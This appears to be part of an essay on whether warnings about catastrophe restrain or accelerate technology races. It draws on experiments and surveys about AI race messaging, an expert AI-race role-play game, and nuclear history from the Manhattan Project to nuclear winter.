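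*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, examined how much uncertainty about a threshold it takes to make cooperation fail. Their theory predicts that collective action succeeds below a certain level of uncertainty and fails above it, and behaviour in the laboratory changed sharply around that level. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews later experiments and reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing only gradual harm.

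Public warnings about AI often give a probability or a date, but researchers disagree about what level of capability would be dangerous. If people treat AI as these players treated the climate, such warnings should produce some restraint, though probably less than the danger justifies. Better evidence about where the danger begins might then increase cooperation more than another description of how terrible the outcome would be. This comparison is too favourable to warnings, because the experimenter told the players that a threshold existed, while many people who hear warnings about AI doubt that there is one.

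*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which groups did better when their members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Committed free riders ignored these messages. The improvement came from cooperative players, who kept contributing after their group had fallen behind its target. These exchanges are more like regular conversations between labs or between governments than public warnings about AI, which usually come from one side and reach rivals who can't easily reply.

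### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a game with a prize for getting ahead, which the climate games lacked. The experiment paired online volunteers and asked each to run a company in a "technological race", without mentioning AI. In every round the players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player in front won 100 units, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level.

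A player who won or tied could have a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers varied this maximum to see whether greater danger would make people more careful.

Raising the maximum risk mostly didn't make players choose more safely. Among the 338 players in the main analysis, the average share of unsafe choices was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had preregistered the comparison between 60% and 90%, and they found practically no difference. They added the 10% version later, after seeing how people played, and its players came from a different mix of countries (69% were South African, against 23% in the 60% version). Once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other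 characteristics, the difference in unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant.

These players were less reckless than they look, because a single unsafe choice can raise expected earnings. In a nine-round race where the maximum risk of a setback is 90% and the rival always plays safe, a player who also plays safe throughout ties and earns 59 units. A player who makes one unsafe choice wins outright and can expect about 99, because the chance of a setback is only 10%. Always choosing unsafe development brings an expected 12. It is easy to slide from one unsafe choice into a habit of them when the rival is doing the same.

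The rival's behaviour was the best predictor of what a player did next. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one, depending on the statistical model. The type of model the researchers had registered in advance gave a smaller ratio of about 1.3, just short of conventional significance. The paper's title also mentions being behind, but the evidence that this affected players' choices is fragile. The effect is significant only in a model that also accounts for each player's first move, and only in rounds after both players chose safe development. A simpler model estimates a slight effect in the opposite direction.

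If real developers behave like these volunteers, a speech about what a rival has just done would affect them more than a speech that calls the risk extreme rather than serious. But in this game a careless winner hurt only itself, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt careful developers who lost the race. Fernández Domingos and Han also told every pair that they were competing for "technological supremacy". Because no group played the game under neutral instructions, the experiment can't show whether race language made anyone less careful.

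### What messages about AI do to opinion

Survey experiments do vary the language. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, a survey of 2,000 American adults opened this subject by telling everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some respondents then read a short article, chosen at random from three:

- A security official argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
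- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- An article about the same danger quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Zhang and Dafoe then asked respondents whether the country should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. Only Musk's warning changed opinion noticeably, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. Neither the nationalist article nor the appeal to common humanity had much effect, although the appeal mentioned the same catastrophic war.

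This is some of the most direct evidence that a warning of catastrophe can make people less eager to race, but the catastrophe was a war between countries, not an AI that escapes control. Even the comparison group had just read that an arms race was beginning, so the weak result for the nationalist article shows only that additional race framing had little further effect.

People also saw less conflict between racing and cooperating than the two chains of argument suggest. The correlation between answers to the two questions was close to zero, and 29% of those who favoured cooperation with China also wanted more military investment. Those who read Musk's warning were more likely to treat racing and cooperating as alternatives. The warning may have worked partly by making respondents aware of a trade-off that most had not considered.

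In a much larger study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments on warnings of extinction with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third, the increase was 0.31, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

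Critics such as *Nature*'s editorial writers fear that doomsday talk draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested for this effect but did not find it consistently. In the first experiment, people who read existential headlines became slightly more worried about AI's capability to cause immediate harm. In the second, such readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, just short of significance after correction. The drop did not recur in the third. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

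That is good evidence about how ordinary readers respond in the minutes after they see a headline. It doesn't refute the complaint that governments neglect present harms, because a minister with a small staff can be distracted in ways that a survey respondent can't. It also doesn't show what worried people would then support. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI, but the main text of their article reports only beliefs about what AI can do, how likely it is and how much it would matter.

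Researchers have studied hopeful talk less. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) described AI's effects on the environment as either positive or negative to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. The positive message made people more optimistic, lowered their support for regulation and increased their support for subsidies to adopt the technology. A utopian message promises much more than cleaner industry, such as an end to disease and scarcity, so it might have a larger effect, or people might not believe it. The result shows that good news can weaken support for regulation even when no rival is mentioned.

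None of these experiments combines a warning about extinction with a claim that China is close behind. That combination matters most for the critics' argument, because race models imply that the two fears have opposite effects. An experiment could give people neither message, one or both, and ask whether they support a slowdown.

Opinion polls are a rough substitute for experiments. They can't show what a message causes, but they do show how answers change when a question mentions a trade-off. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% gave it a 10. In a June 2026 poll of 3,488 adults, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 22% thought such leadership not too important or not at all important. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize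 AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when voters were asked to choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. Many Americans evidently want their country to lead in AI but would give up that lead for the sake of safety, so politicians can cite polls to support either faster development or stricter rules.

RAND also found that people more familiar with AI cared more about the US leading in AI but were no more worried about China leading. Its researchers infer that many people see leading as an opportunity to seize, and that worry about China comes from broader attitudes toward that country. If so, promises about AI might strengthen the wish for the US to lead even among people who don't fear China.

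### How common the language is

Experiments can show how a message affects someone who reads it, but its effect on a country also depends on how many people come across it. For *Mainframes* (2020), Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*, published between 2012 and 2019, for descriptions of AI as a contest. The number of articles that used this language grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015.

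They also sorted the articles by purpose. Most used the language of competition to explain the state of the world, while a growing share used it to urge a change or to criticise the idea of a race. In the United States, those urging a change came mainly from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

A larger count followed a year later. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI between 2012 and 2020. They looked for four themes:

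| Theme | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year its share peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| A world without work | 688 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| An economic gold rush | 670 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Competition was the most common theme, about as common in 2020 as the other three combined. But more than 95% of the articles used none of the four. Much of the coverage was business news, and readers of ordinary newspapers in those years would have seen the race story only occasionally.

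The count is a poor measure of existential-risk rhetoric. The researchers included "existential risk" among the search terms for killer robots, alongside terms about autonomous weapons and the laws of war, so a warning about superintelligence and a campaign against armed drones fell into the same category. The gold rush theme covers productivity and wealth, which are only part of what utopians promise. The competition category probably contains noise too. It included items in which words such as "battle" or "competition" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI, and its largest source was PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. Some of those 380 items may only be about companies competing for customers.

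Talk of killer robots and talk of competition both peaked in 2015 as shares of AI coverage. Frightening stories may have led to more stories about a race, but the shared peak is equally consistent with a single cause for both, such as a surge of attention to military AI. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that a hardening of the debate among foreign policy specialists between 2012 and 2015 may have later encouraged general audiences to see a competition, but yearly totals can't show whether it did.

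Their data also stop two years before ChatGPT appeared. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, describes a newer sample of 300,000 words from politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Its four dominant images are a journey, a journey that is also a race, a war, and a building project. Stone argues that the public ends up thinking in the companies' terms because companies, unlike campaigners, choose their images deliberately.

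Comparing Stone's sample with CSET's articles can't show whether race talk has grown, because CSET counted keywords in news stories, while Stone looked for metaphors in what particular groups said. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, complains that researchers in this field define and measure metaphors inconsistently, and proposes a common method.

### Experts who play at racing

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge developed Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise whose players usually know a good deal about AI, unlike students and newspaper readers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. In 39 of them, at least some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. In at least ten, more than half already worked in the field.

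Teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and divide their research between making AI more capable and making it safe. They can keep these choices secret. The most advanced AI in the game is roughly equivalent to AGI. When a team deploys it, a dice roll usually helps decide whether it is safe, and the odds depend on the safety work done beforehand.

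The companies spent much of their time persuading governments that safety was important. In their own research they often neglected it until the last moment, then hurriedly tried to fill the gaps or get governments to pay for the work. In almost every game the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy its AI a chance to wait, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

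Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe or work to prevent one. These players had heard the warnings, and many believed them, but they still deployed when playing a company with a rival close behind, so ignorance can't explain the decision. This is the most discouraging evidence from these simulations for anyone who hopes that fear of catastrophe will restrain the labs.

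But the game pushed them in that direction. Teams had victory conditions and limited time, and a bad dice roll would not kill anyone. Players were also acting a part, and those who believed that real companies neglect safety would portray them that way. The results may therefore partly measure how familiar experts are with the idea of an AI race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had no comparison group that played without a rival, which would have helped to separate the effect of competition from the effect of players' expectations about how companies behave.

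Their evidence also depends heavily on what three facilitators remembered, and these facilitators had helped design the game and also wrote the paper. They had filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, and they acknowledge that they may have steered the stories. Their claim about delay is probably more reliable than most, because it concerns a specific choice that they put to the players directly.

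Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and agreed on strict verification. Players who became alarmed in the final turn mostly rushed into negotiations that failed.

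### The people who were not tested

None of these studies tested how the heads of AI labs or senior officials act after being given a warning. The closest are four Intelligence Rising games held for AI companies, but the facilitators pooled their observations of those games with the rest, and a company's employees don't necessarily make the same decisions as its chief executive would.

The gap could distort the results in either direction. The leader of an AI lab has far more to lose than £2, and has advisers, private information and months to think, all of which might encourage caution. But the leader also has investors who expect a return, and may believe that a rival's AI would be more dangerous than the lab's own, which might encourage racing. The two players in the experiment were identical and knew it, so neither had that belief about a rival as a reason to race.

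A headline warning of extinction can shift the opinion of someone who has never thought about it, but the people who run labs have heard such warnings for years, and some have issued their own. The basic message has probably already had whatever effect it was going to have on them. To affect them now, a new warning would have to include something they didn't know, perhaps about a particular model or about what a rival is prepared to do.

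The survey evidence applies more directly to politicians, because they need the votes of people like the respondents. A senator who is unmoved by talk of catastrophe may still notice if it makes voters less willing to pay for an arms race. But respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster they prefer strict rules, and they may care more about prices when they vote. A senator would need to know how many of them would change their vote over AI, which the surveys do not measure.

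## Nuclear weapons: when fear sped up the arms race and when it led to restraint

Governments have declassified much of what their leaders said in private about nuclear weapons. Historians can therefore study how powerful people act after hearing a warning of catastrophe, which experiments on AI have not tested. Between 1939 and 1991, scientists and officials repeatedly warned that nuclear weapons could destroy cities, countries or humanity. Some of these warnings sped up the arms race, and others helped to slow it.

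### The fear of a German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. He had fled the Nazis, and after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938, he feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In the summer of 1939 he helped write a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it.

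*Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39* (Einstein, 1939) is milder than its reputation. Einstein called a chain reaction almost certain "in the immediate future" but bombs only "conceivable". He thought a bomb carried by boat might destroy a port, but that it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He asked for someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, for money to speed up their experiments and for attention to the uranium supply, but not for a project to build a bomb. He mentioned Germany only in the last paragraph, where he noted that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines and that scientists in Berlin were repeating some of the American work. Alexander Sachs, who read the letter to Roosevelt, added his own comments stressing the danger of such research in German hands (Library of Congress, 2020).

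Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt had much effect on when the United States got the bomb. Roosevelt's government responded by setting up a committee, which recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments. By early 1941 the committee considered a bomb possible in theory but unlikely any time soon. A British group, the MAUD Committee, then concluded that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought. Its emissary convinced Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and in October 1941 Roosevelt approved an atomic program.

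Fear of Germany also motivated the British work. The refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations prompted it, were as worried as Szilárd. But when Roosevelt heard about the German danger in 1939, he approved only a small research effort. His government started the large one after experts told it that a bomb was practical.

American scientists' fear of a German bomb grew along with their own project and peaked in mid-1942, just as they moved from research to production, according to Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* That June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German program and assumed that its scientists were as capable as his own. His alarm also served his aim of speeding up the American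 work.

The assumption was reasonable, since the Germans understood the basic possibilities, but that same month they decided against a large project. Belfield (2022) gives three reasons in *Are you really in a race?* The Germans expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. They needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons. And their leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, could not guarantee that an explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

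American physicists had considered that last danger as well. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton said he would rather have accepted Nazi rule than risk ending human life. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the odds of that had been worse than about three in a million. Calculations persuaded the physicists that the air would not burn, and they went ahead. Compton evidently thought extinction far worse than defeat, and in the race models that belief makes competitors careful. It did not slow the project, because he no longer thought extinction was a real possibility.

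By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German bomb program was making no progress, and the Federation of American Scientists (1994) says that British atomic scientists knew this as early as that summer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but he refused to treat that as final while any doubt remained. In February Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, told members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy", but by June he was speaking of the race in the past tense.

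In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves insisted on complete proof until the spring of 1945. Nobody could have given him that proof much earlier, because Germany might still have been hiding a project. Wellerstein observes that the possibility of a German bomb was so unacceptable that it could justify nearly anything.

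Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, was the only scientist who left. He wrote in *Rotblat Account* that he asked to go once it became evident, late in 1944, that the Germans had abandoned their project. Groves had already shocked him that March by remarking over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Colleagues who stayed most often told Rotblat that they were curious whether the theory would prove correct. Some hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

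Rotblat's motives for leaving may have been more complicated. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports biographer Andrew Brown's argument that the British partly pushed him out. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship, and Groves disliked having foreigners on the project who might take its secrets home. This hardly affects what Rotblat observed about his colleagues. According to the CERN Courier, many of them had by then begun to fear a post-war arms race, yet few asked whether they should continue. Fear of Germany had helped to start the project, but the work continued after that fear was gone because the people involved had acquired other reasons to finish.

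### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A month later the Gaither Committee, which President Dwight Eisenhower had asked to study defence against a Soviet attack, warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. The United States could not then retaliate, so the Soviet Union could attack or blackmail it. This fear was based on figures from American intelligence analysts.

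| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs the analysts expected |
|---|---|
| November 1957 | 500 by the end of 1962, or a year earlier in a crash program |
| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers by mid-1961 (Army and Navy: only 50 missiles) |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time (Air Force: about 50) |

In fact, the Soviet Union had four ICBMs. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* adds that the United States never had fewer deployed than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

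The figure of 500 was first applied to bombers, according to a chapter by Fred Kaplan reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In 1956 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union could soon have 500 long-range bombers. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers of new bombers at a Moscow factory and found numbers ending in 10 to 14 and in 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19. The factory was therefore making planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, and the Soviet Union had far fewer bombers than predicted. After Sputnik, analysts predicted 500 missiles instead. They still believed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to destroy American forces, so they concluded that the leaders had chosen to do it with missiles.

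Many people gained from high estimates of the Soviet missile force. The Air Force could use them to justify a larger budget, while the Army and Navy, which competed for the same money, made much lower estimates. Senator Stuart Symington heard claims of secret Soviet tests from an executive at Convair, the company that made the American Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes his response to uncertainty about the numbers: "I want us to err on the side of security." This reasoning holds only if extra missiles make a country safer, which depends on how its rival responds. Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what became of the missing bombers, and the answer made him sceptical of the missile estimates.

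Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War in 1971, began working on nuclear strategy in 1958 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the Air Force. He and his colleagues sincerely believed they were saving the world. He worked 70 hours a week and did not join the pension plan, because he doubted he would live to collect it.

RAND's analysts also had worse information than they realised. From 1959 on, most of them saw only the Air Force's estimates. They tried to be cautious by asking what would happen if the Soviet Union attacked with only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, without knowing that other agencies expected as few as 50. Their secret clearances gave them confidence in numbers that the agencies were still arguing about.

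New satellite photographs settled the matter in 1961. Ellsberg later recalled the revised estimate as exactly four missiles, and Belfield dates it to June. The declassified text in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) shows that the correction came in September and gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers. Either figure was far too low for a surprise attack that would disarm the United States. Ellsberg also took the small number as evidence about Soviet aims, because the Soviet Union could have built many more missiles in the years when they would have been most useful for conquest, and it had not tried.

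Russian records support that reading. At the JFK Library, the historian Timothy Naftali said that Soviet leaders feared an American attack and were not seeking the ability to strike first. In late 1959 Nikita Khrushchev decided to cut conventional forces and spend more on consumers while his engineers developed better missiles. The decision left his country weak for several years, and he kept boasting about its missiles to hide this.

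Meanwhile, the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs, and it did not stop when the gap vanished. Before Sputnik, Eisenhower had thought 20 to 40 land-based missiles would be enough. Kennedy's adviser Jerome Wiesner suggested roughly ten times as many, while the general in charge of the bomber force wanted 10,000. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In an October 1961 speech, Kennedy's government revealed that America was ahead. Kennedy then said he would do whatever was needed "to protect our lead", according to Reeves's *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*.

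Fear of a missile gap can't directly explain the missiles that Kennedy's government ordered after learning that there was no gap. Bargaining among the services, Congress and the White House explains them better, although some members of Congress did not yet know that the gap didn't exist. The fear had, however, changed how many missiles the participants considered reasonable. By then the Soviet Union also had good reason to worry. In July 1961 military and intelligence leaders had briefed Kennedy on plans for a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, and The American Prospect reports that some of them apparently thought the United States might have enough missile superiority by late 1963 for such an attack to succeed.

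### The lesson Belfield draws for AI

Belfield wrote about Szilárd and Ellsberg in 2022, two years before a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to build AGI. He worried that decent, intelligent people who fear AI would come to believe in an "AGI gap" and push for a sprint of their own. If their rival was not sprinting, they would only make a dangerous technology arrive sooner. He advised them to make sure they are really in a race, to be wary of secrecy and to remember that a project can't succeed without its experts.

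Belfield estimates that the scientists who campaigned for the Manhattan Project and worked on it may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, though this is speculative. Wellerstein's argument concerns only the Einstein letter, so he could be right that it mattered little even if Belfield is right about the scientists' efforts as a whole. But once British physicists had shown that a bomb was practical, some government would probably have built one during the Cold War even without a German threat.

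Readers of Belfield's essay raised two better objections. One argued that the essay shows hindsight bias, because a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that the Americans were right to guard against even an uncertain chance of it. Belfield largely agrees and calls the decision of 1939 to 1942 defensible. Another reader pointed out that in both of his main cases, people overestimated their rival. He mentions underestimates only briefly, including an American prediction that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build an atomic bomb, when it took four. Belfield replied that he meant the essay as a cautionary tale and made no claim about which error is more common.

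His case is strongest for the period after Americans learned the facts. In 1944 and again in 1961, they found out that they were well ahead, and almost nobody slowed down. Good intelligence about Chinese AI might prevent an unnecessary sprint, but these episodes suggest that it would help much less once contracts, careers and political promises depended on the sprint.

Belfield also describes a mistaken race in biological weapons. President Richard Nixon ended the American program in 1969, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet government assumed that the Americans would cheat and built the largest program in history. American restraint did not reassure Soviet officials, because they had no way to confirm it and were inclined to doubt it.

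### Warnings after Hiroshima

Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb were among the first to warn of an arms race. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago led by the physicist James Franck, with Szilárd as a member, sent the government what is now called the Franck Report. The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. It also predicted that without an international agreement, a race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the United States first revealed that it had the bomb, even through a demonstration.

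Four leading physicists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Szilárd then collected about 70 signatures on a petition warning that uncontrolled rival arsenals would put cities in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation", but it never reached President Harry Truman. Szilárd also recalled meeting James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, that May to warn him of the danger. By Szilárd's account, Byrnes thought instead that a display of the bomb might make the Soviet Union more manageable in Eastern Europe.

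Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb two weeks after Hiroshima. His spies had kept him informed about the American project for years, so he knew the bomb was important without speeches about it. The attack showed him what it could do and that the Americans were willing to use it.

With the secret out, the scientists took their warnings to the public. They founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and wrote a bestselling book, *One World or None* (1946), which described an atomic attack on New York. Their one clear success at home was helping to defeat a bill that would have given the military substantial control over atomic research; Congress created a civilian commission instead. Their larger aim was to put atomic energy under international control.

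The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the scientists' campaign partly backfired. The scientists hoped that frightened citizens would demand world cooperation, but as relations with the Soviet Union got worse, those citizens could instead conclude that the safest course was to have more bombs than anyone else. Critics now make the same complaint about AI warnings. There is some evidence for it in the nuclear case, although the Soviet takeover of Eastern Europe would have hardened American opinion whatever the physicists said.

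The government did consider international control. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its main scientific thinker, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. No country would be allowed to have such a plant of its own, so inspectors would not have to guess what it was for. If a government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know at once, and it would still need perhaps a year to make bombs.

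Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations that June, told the delegates that they faced a choice "between the quick and the dead". He added the conditions that violators would face certain punishment and that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban and destroy all atomic weapons and then discuss controls. Two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved his plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never put into effect.

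Historians disagree about who was more to blame. Belfield cites Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who stress a lack of American interest, and John Lewis Gaddis, who stresses Stalin's distrust. The order of the steps was also an obstacle. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its program while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed with no way to know whether Stalin was secretly building bombs. Leaders on both sides could have sincerely feared atomic war and still refused, because each plan left one side exposed while it waited for the other to act.

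### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before most American experts expected it. Some scientists and officials responded by proposing a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its committee of scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, and all eight who attended the October meeting recommended against the program.

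Their reasons were partly practical, since nobody yet had a workable design and the effort would use up materials for ordinary atomic bombs. They also objected on moral grounds. Six wrote that such a bomb might become "a weapon of genocide", and the other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Fermi and Rabi suggested that Truman invite other countries to pledge not to build it, and pointed out that the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

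Supporters of the hydrogen bomb, including the physicist Edward Teller and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that the Soviet Union would build one anyway. On January 31, 1950, Truman met three senior advisers for about seven minutes. By Lilienthal's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build one, and when his advisers said yes, he decided the United States had no choice. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion in 1953 and one of fully modern design in 1955.

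Truman did not ask how likely the Soviet leaders were to hold back if the Americans did. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Soviet work had begun before Truman's decision, so this race was real, unlike those driven by fear of a German bomb and a missile gap.

Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on the American program, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that Truman could have waited anyway. The United States had a large stock of atomic bombs and was developing one with a yield of about half a megaton, more than 30 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. York thought that even if the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb first, the Americans could have caught up before it mattered. If he was right, Soviet progress gave Truman a reason to do research and watch for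 a test, but did not force him to race. The pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed might have failed, but the United States would have lost little by trying it.

Several of the opponents kept working on nuclear weapons after Truman overruled them. Belfield repeats Ellsberg's belief that the only person who left the hydrogen bomb program in protest was Ellsberg's own father, who designed factories. This weakens the idea that expert warnings carry an implied threat to quit, since Truman had no reason to think he would lose his scientists if he rejected their advice.

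### The Cuban crisis and the test ban

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev had sent them partly to protect the island and partly to make up for his shortage of missiles that could reach the United States, so the American build-up of the previous years helped cause the crisis. For 13 days the two governments came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

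Kennedy and Khrushchev both drew back from the Cuban missile crisis, and within a year they had opened a direct line between their capitals and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. This looks like the best case for fear as a source of restraint, because the leaders who had caused the crisis also made the treaty, and the main thing that had changed was that they had lived through the crisis. In a June 1963 speech, Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their own attitudes toward the Soviet Union, and he worked hard to win the Senate's approval for the treaty.

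Fear brought the leaders to an agreement, but the treaty banned only the kinds of tests they could check for. The governments had been negotiating since 1958, under pressure from a public alarmed by radioactive fallout. They wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on how to detect underground tests, which are easily confused with small earthquakes. The Americans asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev offered no more than three. In the end they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the other's territory, and allowed underground tests.

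The treaty reduced fallout but not the number of weapons. Both countries kept testing underground, and American military leaders supported the treaty on the condition that the United States could keep doing so vigorously. Fear from the Cuban missile crisis pushed the Soviet government into a build-up as well as the treaty. The diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that his country would never again let itself be treated this way, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

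Satellites had ended American fears of a missile gap by showing how few missiles the Soviet Union had. They later made it possible to limit missiles. In 1972 the two countries froze the number of their ICBM launchers, and each relied on its own satellites to count the other's.

### Nuclear winter and the agreements of the 1980s

Fear rose again in 1983. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and in November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. A Soviet double agent, Oleg Gordievsky, told the British that officials in Moscow had feared the exercise might be cover for a real attack. Historians still dispute how seriously Soviet leaders took the danger, but the reports concerned President Ronald Reagan, who wrote in his diary that month that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being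 attacked" that he ought to reassure them.

That autumn a group of American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, warned of a new danger, which they called nuclear winter. They calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the continents so severely that crops would fail. In their main scenario, temperatures far from the coasts fell well below freezing for months, so a country that struck first might starve even if no one retaliated.

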